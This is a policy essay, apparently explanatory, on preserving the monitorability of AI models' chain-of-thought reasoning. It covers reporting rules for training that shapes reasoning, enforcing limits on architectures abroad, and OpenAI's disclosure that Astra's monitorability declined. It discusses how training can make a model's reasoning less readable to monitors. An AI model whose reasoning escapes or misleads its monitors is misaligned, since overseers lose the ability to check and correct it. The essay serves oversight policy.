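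Hiding the reasoning does not remove all the pressure on it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can affect the reasoning too. A rule could address this pressure by requiring developers to report any training that rewards or penalises the content or length of the chain of thought. Inspectors could check these reports by interviewing staff, as Redwood suggests for architecture. Sponsor notices do not create this pressure, because a company can disclose its instruction without showing anyone the reasoning.

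### Competitors that do not comply

A developer that reports honestly may look worse than one that reports nothing. A law can remove this disadvantage within a market by applying the same reporting duty to every company that sells there, including foreign ones. The extra work would be modest, since the leading developers already run many of the tests. Developers of open-weight models would reveal even less by reporting, because anyone who downloads a model can already study its reasoning and architecture.

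Limits on architectures are much harder to enforce. A foreign laboratory could use a forbidden design internally, gain the savings and never sell the model in the country that banned it. The most ambitious answer is *Plan A* from the AI Futures Project, which proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI. Under the plan, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, any code or design that one AI researcher could see would be open to all of them. The two countries could then discuss a dangerous method and perhaps ban it. Such openness would make secret violations difficult, but each country would first have to give up research secrets it now regards as an advantage.

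### Does disclosure change what developers do?

OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability in unusual detail and released the model anyway. The disclosure drew criticism from researchers, and Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an assessment of the risks. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that the threat of reputational damage may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

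One release is weak evidence about disclosure in general. OpenAI argued that Astra's better behaviour justified the release, and nobody knows how much further monitorability would have fallen if the company had expected to keep the results secret. The disclosure had some effect outside the company. Redwood published its proposal a week later, and Shah and Dragan's essay followed within two weeks.

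OpenAI published the results on the day it released the model, which left outsiders little chance to influence the decision to release it. A stronger rule would require developers to send the results to a regulator several weeks before release and let the regulator delay the release. It could also require each developer to state in advance how large a fall in monitorability would stop a release. OpenAI has promised to observe such a limit but has not published a figure.
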